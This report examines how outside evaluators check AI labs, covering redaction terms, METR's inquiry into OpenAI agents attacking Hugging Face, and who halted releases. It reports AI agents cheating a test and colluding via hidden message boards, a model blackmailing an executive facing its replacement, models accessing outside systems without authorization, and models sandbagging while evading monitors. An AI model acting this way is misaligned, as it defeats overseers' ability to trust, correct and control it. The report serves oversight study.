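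### Examiners inside banks

Researchers can use American bank examiners to study how working inside a company affects checkers whom the company does not pay. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed teams of examiners at the largest banks. They worked for the New York Fed, and the banks could not dismiss them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He interviewed about two dozen people, most of them from the Fed. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, colleagues who softened findings until everyone could agree, and a widespread fear of speaking up. One employee said he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

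An on-site bank examiner depends on the bank's staff for documents and explanations, and may get faster answers by asking friendly questions than hostile ones. An evaluator inside an AI lab will face the same temptation to stay friendly. Many of the lab's employees will also worry about the same dangers as the evaluator, which could make their reassurances especially persuasive.

Beim recommended hiring examiners who were willing to challenge the banks and encouraging them to do it. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and assigned to Goldman Sachs, seemed to be such an examiner. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and she released secret recordings of their meetings. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for her findings. Hockett (2014), a law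 professor who had worked with the New York Fed's legal department, told a Senate hearing that the revelations pointed to possible failures to carry out the recommendations made after the crisis.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* criticizes Beim for treating capture as a management problem, arguing that it follows from giving regulators so much power. But Beim's evidence is too limited to settle whether better management could have prevented capture. He spoke to people after a catastrophe, when many wanted to explain what had gone wrong, and he had no comparison group of examiners who visited banks only occasionally.

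State and federal bank examiners offer a better comparison. They take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and three other economists reported in 2014 that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Both groups went inside the banks, so presence alone can't explain the difference. The economists thought that state regulators worried more about the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources. A government evaluator might be similarly lenient towards a lab that employs many people nearby.

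The same study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Career prospects can even encourage strictness, since a company may want to hire the person who found the most faults. An AI evaluator who discovers a serious flaw in one lab's model becomes more attractive to other labs. But this applies less to someone who wants to join a particular lab, or who has to report that a lab's executives behaved badly.

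Moving evaluators between labs would limit how much being on site influences them, but they would spend more of their time learning new systems. If an evaluator takes two months to learn a lab's systems, a four-month stay leaves half the time for productive work, while a two-year stay leaves 92%. A lab could instead host evaluators for long periods while colleagues who never visit it read the same records and write the conclusions. Those colleagues would know less about how the lab works day to day, but they would have no friendships there that might influence what they write.

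### What labs publish about their own models

Employees of AI companies regularly publish findings that embarrass their employer, even though it provides their pay, promotions and colleagues. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 made up answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, about twice the rate of an earlier model. The following month, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI admitted that it had released the update even though some expert testers had sensed a problem.

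Dependence doesn't always silence people, or none of this would have been published. Professional norms clearly have some influence on what researchers report. Researchers build their careers on interesting results, and a lab that hid obvious faults would lose their respect, and some of them might leave.

The published findings are still a selected sample, like published drug trials, and they tend to be ones a lab can publish without much harm to itself. The blackmail experiment made Anthropic's competitors look bad too, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did exactly as badly as Claude, and it supported Anthropic's argument that AI is dangerous enough to need careful companies. A finding that one lab's managers had ignored a warning, or that its next product was too dangerous to sell, would harm that lab far more.

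Some reports suggest that labs hold back unwelcome research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had become more reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini models look bad. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, the economist who moved from OpenAI to METR, told colleagues when he left that his team faced a tension between doing rigorous research and advocating for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work. These are only a few people's accounts, but outsiders seldom learn about a paper that a company has stopped.

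Labs seem most reliable about claims that others can check. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own tests of models released between 2023 and 2025. Most scores matched closely, so systematic exaggeration seems rare. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat that test, so someone would probably catch a lab that inflated its score. But outsiders cannot easily repeat an experiment on an unreleased model, or check a company's statement that its monitoring would catch a deceptive model.

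A regulator could test whether labs are as reliable about claims outsiders can't check as about claims they can. It could draw 50 statements at random from the safety reports that accompany new models, 25 of each kind, and give an independent team enough access to test them all. Suppose 23 of the checkable statements held up but only 15 of the others did. The gap might partly exist because the other statements address harder questions, so the team would need to record whether each error was an honest mistake and whether it made the lab look safer or less safe than it was. If most of the errors made the lab look safer, the checkers' dependence on the lab would be a likely cause.

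## How much outside researchers are allowed to see

Outside researchers can check a lab's claims only as far as their access allows. Some have only a customer account, while others have worked in a lab's offices and questioned its staff. Deeper access lets them answer harder questions, but labs usually want more control over publication in return.

### From a customer's account to the lab's offices

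Anyone can buy access to a released model, measure how well it performs and invite others to repeat the measurements. But a customer tests the model together with the filters around it. If a request to explain a cyberattack fails, the customer may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. Customers also struggle to find rare behaviour. A researcher who sees no misbehaviour in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that it happens less than about once in 1,000 such tests. A lab that runs ten million similar tasks could still see it nearly 10,000 times.

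To learn what the model itself can do, researchers need a version without the filters, ideally one that rarely refuses. They can then estimate what a criminal could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. They also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Even harmless work can require a model without filters. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used one of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, and filters against hacking hindered the analysis until OpenAI switched them off.

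Labs have good reason to be careful with such versions. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models in this way.

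Outside researchers with access to an unreleased model can warn of a danger before the model reaches the public. Until about 2025, this access was often limited. Some companies required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval, and METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

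Even a well-run test of an unreleased model mostly establishes a minimum for what the model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

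Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and labs tend to show customers only a summary. The raw text can suggest why a model did something, but it can also mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it had repeatedly written in its reasoning. Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

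Another Claude model, an internal research model, stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model, it continued the attack in most cases. An investigator who can read a model's reasoning but not run the model cannot discover this, and might find the original record reassuring.

Outside researchers can learn from internal documents and interviews how a lab trains, uses and monitors its models, which they cannot learn by testing a model. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it saw both the full text and the public version, so it could also comment on what Anthropic had cut. It obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both organizations revised their documents several times. In May 2026 METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a later risk report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public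 report broadly as the updated review anticipated.

Access to documents can also help outside researchers disagree openly with a company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider without the private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data could have suspected this but would have struggled to argue for it.

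Researchers who work on a lab's premises can ask a question, receive new data and ask a better question the same day. They can also examine material that the lab won't share off-site, or test systems that exist only inside the lab. METR has sent staff to Anthropic and OpenAI, for three weeks each time, to test the monitoring of internal agents.

None of this guarantees that outsiders will find the most important problems. Anthropic had complete access to Mythos 5, but its checks before release gave no warning that the model would misbehave as seriously as it later did.

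### What outsiders may publish

Two assessments that METR carried out at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show how outside researchers who are allowed to see more can end up able to publish less of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was the lighter assessment and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. For the other assessment, the study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw far more, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Anthropic had little reason to block or redact the lighter review, perhaps because METR had seen much less that a competitor would want.

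METR's main protection against misleading redactions is the right to tell readers about them. In the study of Anthropic's research, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended heavily on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

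Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second outside group could read the same material in confidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, without revealing anything more to Anthropic's competitors.

Some redactions matter much less. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato, who described them on METR's behalf, said that none affected its conclusions. But readers had less evidence for checking how METR had interpreted the model's reasoning.

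### Terms of the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face inquiry

METR negotiated very different terms for its two best-known projects of 2026.

| | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Subject | Risks from agents used inside the companies | Seven agreed questions about one attack |
| Period covered | 16 February to 16 March | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
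| Models METR could run | Each company's most capable internal models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved |
| Raw reasoning | Yes | Yes, but with a limit of 30 verbatim extracts in the public report |
| Redaction | Each company could remove or anonymize its own non-public information | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| What companies could not block | Publication of the report | A description of the inquiry's scope and terms |
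| Withdrawal | Possible without public notice | OpenAI had already announced the inquiry |

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could use, and METR wrote the public report itself. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it but not veto it. This was an improvement on the older agreements that required their approval. Covering four companies in one report also helped, since no single company could treat it as a verdict on its own products.

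The right to leave silently was a larger concession. A company could read a critical private report, withdraw before approving any of its information for publication, and never appear in the public version. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another began and left. METR offered this option to persuade companies to join a pilot with no established rules. If such assessments become routine, it would be better to announce the participants at the start, so that a company that withdrew would at least have to explain why.

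METR also admitted to holding back in smaller ways. It said it had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions because it needed good relationships with companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but relevance is a matter of judgement, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back may set the standard too high. Without comparisons, the worst of the four companies faced little more pressure than the best.

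METR stood by its conclusions despite these compromises. One reader commented on the report's summary that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true of any single report, but less so once customers or legislators start asking why a company has no outside assessment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test of hacking skills. In early July 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but they found a way to leave messages and began working together. On 11 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging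 Face.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

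OpenAI asked METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The extra visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had reasoned and done, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. Readers would have had to trust that OpenAI hadn't missed anything important. After METR pointed out this weakness in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR already had some of these.

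METR could then test for itself how complete the records were. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts covered the agents behind only 95% of the messages, the chance of tracing all 100 would be less than 1%. METR concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it still relied on the company for the messages themselves.

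Three people could not read records this long in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These copies produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often favored the agent whose record it was reading, and could not rule out that it had sometimes lied. A lab can therefore share nearly everything but still give investigators too little time to understand it.

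Even so, METR corrected an important part of the public story. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found from the raw reasoning that the agents had already worked out how to generate answers. They broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained improperly. METR also described the agents' instructions, which told them to use only the specified weakness. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt.

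### What METR could not investigate

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions with METR. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones that METR had proposed in public a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions were sensible but almost entirely about the agents. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised the company's systems, or whether its planned remedies were adequate.

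METR also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI staff had said publicly that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, and that agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI had a reasonable explanation for ending the inquiry's coverage on that date, since the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened that day, but this choice also excluded some of the most embarrassing events.

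The public therefore had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of its conduct. The company admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report was not part of METR's job.

The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents either. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a defensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's view of its own incidents. A lab could keep such a model locked most of the time and still let investigators run it on isolated computers.

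METR disclosed that it wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI and avoid deterring other labs from inviting outsiders. It wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

Critics who said the inquiry was not independent objected that OpenAI could cut the text and controlled future invitations. Some called for access and editorial freedom like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. The board takes technical help from manufacturers but keeps them out of its analysis. One critic thought METR should have publicly withdrawn when it could not investigate where the agents' plans had begun. Another pointed out that OpenAI had already announced the inquiry, so METR had some leverage to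 demand more.

METR answered that it had disclosed the limits, stood by its substantive conclusions and knew of no important redaction that the report failed to mention. It thanked OpenAI for its openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. METR appears to have been largely free to reach its own conclusions about the agents, including some unflattering to OpenAI, but it was not free to investigate the company. "Independent" describes its work on the agents fairly well, but a reader who saw only that word might assume that METR had also examined whether OpenAI was to blame.

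If METR had withdrawn, that limit would have been more obvious, but the public would have lost the transcripts and the correction to OpenAI's first account. Refusing at the start would make more sense if a lab ruled out the question the public most needed answered. METR could also have published each request it made for evidence and OpenAI's reply, if the agreement allowed it.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, with help from groups such as METR, because no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise.

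### The access METR asked for

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough inquiry would need. According to The Decoder's list of the main requirements, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They should have complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked, and be able to interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour.

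For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which a lab removes part of the training data and checks whether the behaviour changes. Suppose investigators suspect that one group of badly designed tasks taught a model to cheat. They might find that the model cheated often on those tasks, but it might have learned to cheat somewhere else. If a copy trained without those tasks cheated much less, that would be good evidence that they were a cause. Such a test could be very expensive for a frontier model, so a lab might have to repeat only part of the training or use a smaller model.

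At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts, but it could not run the main model or investigate the training. METR had estimated that a full investigation might take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts quickly. The Hugging Face inquiry was narrow and, by that standard, fairly successful. The danger is that a lab will treat the quick inquiry as sufficient.

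Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents. According to Anthropic, METR may examine transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents to look for a wider pattern. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but the agreement still allows Anthropic to refuse an extension.

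Preparing for the investigation helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident eventually, but having to give evidence to an outside group made it check its own work sooner.

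### Outsiders with an employee's access

A researcher can also use a lab's models much as its employees do while keeping a job elsewhere. In 2024 Anthropic gave Greenblatt this kind of access to study whether Claude 3 Opus would scheme against its developers. He had done most of the work at Redwood with his existing access. Working with Anthropic's staff, he could repeat some experiments in simpler and better ways and add others. In some of the finished study's experiments, the researchers trained Claude 3 Opus further, which ordinary customers could not do.

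Greenblatt became a contractor because this was the most convenient legal arrangement. He asked Anthropic to pay him as little as possible, and it paid him less than it otherwise would have and gave him no shares. His contract barred him from revealing confidential information without written permission, even after the work ended, but did not stop him from criticizing the company.

He thought the arrangement had advantages because an outsider could study a lab's models without depending on the lab for a career, and the lab would have less control over how the public understood the results. Outside researchers might also keep labs from duplicating each other's work.

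Critics replied that anyone who hopes to get access again has a reason not to offend the lab. Greenblatt accepted this but pointed out that it applies to every researcher who needs a lab's models, whether or not the lab employs them. He thought working elsewhere and owning no shares in the lab still removed a substantial part of the conflict of interest. The evidence on auditors suggests he was right to care about pay and employment.

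Under later plans, Anthropic would give similar access to a whole team of evaluators from Accenture, and OpenAI would do the same for a team from Apollo. But evaluators need different terms from researchers. Greenblatt chose a question that Anthropic was willing to help him study, and he could publish his experiments without revealing many of the company's secrets. An evaluator may have to report that a manager ignored a warning or that a safeguard failed, and a contract like Greenblatt's would let the lab keep that information confidential.

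## Who has delayed, limited or stopped a release

Safety workers' findings affect a release only if someone with authority acts on them. Since 2022, AI companies have launched some models despite their testers' doubts, offered others only to selected customers and cancelled at least one launch. They usually announce these decisions in the company's name, so outsiders seldom learn who made them, though they can often learn who found the problem.

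### Launches that went ahead

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve important releases. In India late that year, Microsoft tested a version of Bing that sometimes used an early GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

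According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. The joint board had the authority to refuse approval, but Microsoft ran the search engine and could start a test without asking. Kokotajlo said once the joint board found out, it also did nothing to stop the wider launch of the new Bing.

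OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Safety staff told The Washington Post that they had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. It has not said who set the date or who approved the release.

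The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated this risk "medium", a level at which its rules permitted release. OpenAI therefore probably did not release a model that its rules prohibited, but the testers had too little time to be sure of that before the launch.

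The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users is a clearer case of a warning that did not stop a release. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI released the update because its scores were good and users in a trial liked it. The company began withdrawing it about three days later, after users complained. It then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

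### The Astra slowdown

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and slowed the model's development.

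The government does not seem to have ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered the information (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The slowdown also followed from OpenAI's written rules for Critical models, so whoever wanted it could cite those rules.

The Astra restrictions overlapped with OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It later resumed this work case by case. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning applied to its latest models intended for release, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer.

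That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the company had firmer evidence of what Astra could do. In one test, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers and conceded that this would also block some legitimate work on closing security holes (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

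Astra behaved much better in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of the runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

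Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only their written reasoning caught Sol almost every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform in secret. Someone at OpenAI had to decide that better behaviour outweighed this loss, and reasonable people could disagree with that decision.

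OpenAI did not name that person or the people who ordered the slowdown. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have given advice and the leadership should have decided, but the company's announcements in August and on 1 September describe neither step. The Next Web pointed out that under the old structure a named team was responsible for judging when a model had become critical, so regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold that team to account afterwards.

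### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026, it dropped the release it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was not always honest about what it had done. It also acted without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

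Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). She may have made the decision, recommended it or only announced it. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, whereas Zeff wrote that OpenAI would abandon this version and focus on making later models safer.

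This is the best evidence so far that safety staff inside OpenAI's research organization can still stop a launch. People with authority heard their concerns and gave up a planned product. But the company was under unusual pressure, and the same warning might have had less effect at a calmer time. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Its president was due at the White House the next day.

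### Mythos and the selected customers

In April 2026, four months before OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public. It gave the model only to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, under the name Project Glasswing. About 40 more organizations later got access, and by June the total was 150, in more than 15 countries, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own software before criminals had anything similar.

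In June Anthropic also released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly who proposed or approved the original restriction. In February the company had withdrawn a pledge to pause training if its models became too capable to control, arguing that a pause by only one developer could make the world less safe. It may therefore have restricted Mythos without a rule requiring it to.

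Unauthorized people can still gain access to a model under restricted release. Members of a Discord group reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions and using a contractor's access. Each added partner brings employees and contractors whose accounts an attacker could steal.

OpenAI restricted two specialized models that April, one for cybersecurity and one for biology. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Jaano Junction in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that he thought the companies were genuinely worried about what such models could do. Restricting a model can also be good business, since selling a dangerous model to a few large customers brings in more money than shelving it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of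 revenue.

A lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot restrict it later. OpenAI planned to release such a model in the summer of 2025. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a second delay within four weeks and said the company needed more time to check high-risk areas (Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*). OpenAI released the model that August. Altman took public responsibility for the delay, although nobody outside the company knows who first asked for it.

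### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers have prompted many fixes but hardly any known release delays. In July 2025, the American institute CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users, soon after its release. CAISI found two flaws that let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

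The British AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a way to disguise harmful requests. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside test in 2026.

These accounts come mostly from the companies, which have more reason to publicize a flaw they fixed than one they ignored. Engineers can also often repair flaws of this kind without retraining the model. Fixing a model that deceives people may take weeks and may not work, so a tester who finds deception is asking the company to do much more.

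Apollo Research came closer to stopping a model in 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to use an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic released a later version that May and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic's own staff had noticed related faults in the early version, so the company might have held it back even without Apollo's advice.

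There seems to be no public case of a METR test delaying a release. METR helped review the methods OpenAI used to estimate the worst misuse of its open-weight model. The outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. This advice on testing improved the evidence behind the release but did not address whether to launch.

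Before Astra's release, the British institute found that, without writing out its reasoning, the model could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for Sol. It also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model evade monitors.

OpenAI published these findings and released Astra. The institute had made no claim about whether monitoring Astra would work overall, so OpenAI did not overrule it. But the institute did not have time to finish testing the model as an agent on longer tasks, where evading a monitor would matter most. A lab that wanted outside tests to influence its launches could agree to wait until the testers finished.

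The table gathers the main decisions. "Not public" means that no name or body appears in the known public accounts.

| Model and date | Who found the problem | Who advised | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | An OpenAI employee alerted a director | The joint safety board was not asked | Microsoft | The test went ahead |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff objected to the short tests | Not public | OpenAI; person not public | Launched on schedule |
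| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Expert testers, then users | Expert testers voiced doubts | OpenAI; person not public | Released, then withdrawn |
| Claude Opus 4, early version, 2025 | Anthropic and Apollo | Apollo advised against any use | Anthropic; person not public | A later version was released |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI wanted more tests | Outside reviewers advised on methods | Altman announced it | Released in August |
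| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Not public | Anthropic; person not public | Selected organizations only |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's testers and experts | Not public | OpenAI; person not public | Slowed, then released with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Not public | OpenAI; Jain announced it | Release dropped |

In every case on this list, the lab itself held the model back, partly because no American law gave an outsider the power to stop a release. The list leaves out delays that companies never disclosed. These could include many routine ones, such as a safety team getting a launch moved by a week before anyone has announced a date.

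### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest formal authority to stop a release at OpenAI. The company created it in May 2024, 15 days after launching GPT-4o, with Altman as one of its members. Altman left the committee that September, and it became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

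The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California obtained several commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing the change.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is below the thresholds in OpenAI's rules. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend board meetings and receive the same information as board members. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance.

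These terms solve some of the problems Caputo identified in OpenAI's earlier arrangements. Altman cannot overrule the committee, and OpenAI could not abolish it quietly. The committee's right to act below the thresholds is especially useful, because a new danger may not fit any category the company has thought to measure. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to act without permission, for example, might not have crossed a threshold for hacking or biological weapons.

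The committee is weaker on information because its members, like most part-time directors, rely on managers' briefings. A manager could prevent a delay, without disobeying anyone, by leaving out a doubtful test result. The committee could reduce this risk by meeting testers without their managers or by commissioning outside tests.

No public record shows that the committee has ever halted a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model, which the company then launched. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the Astra slowdown or set out its plans for releasing the model.

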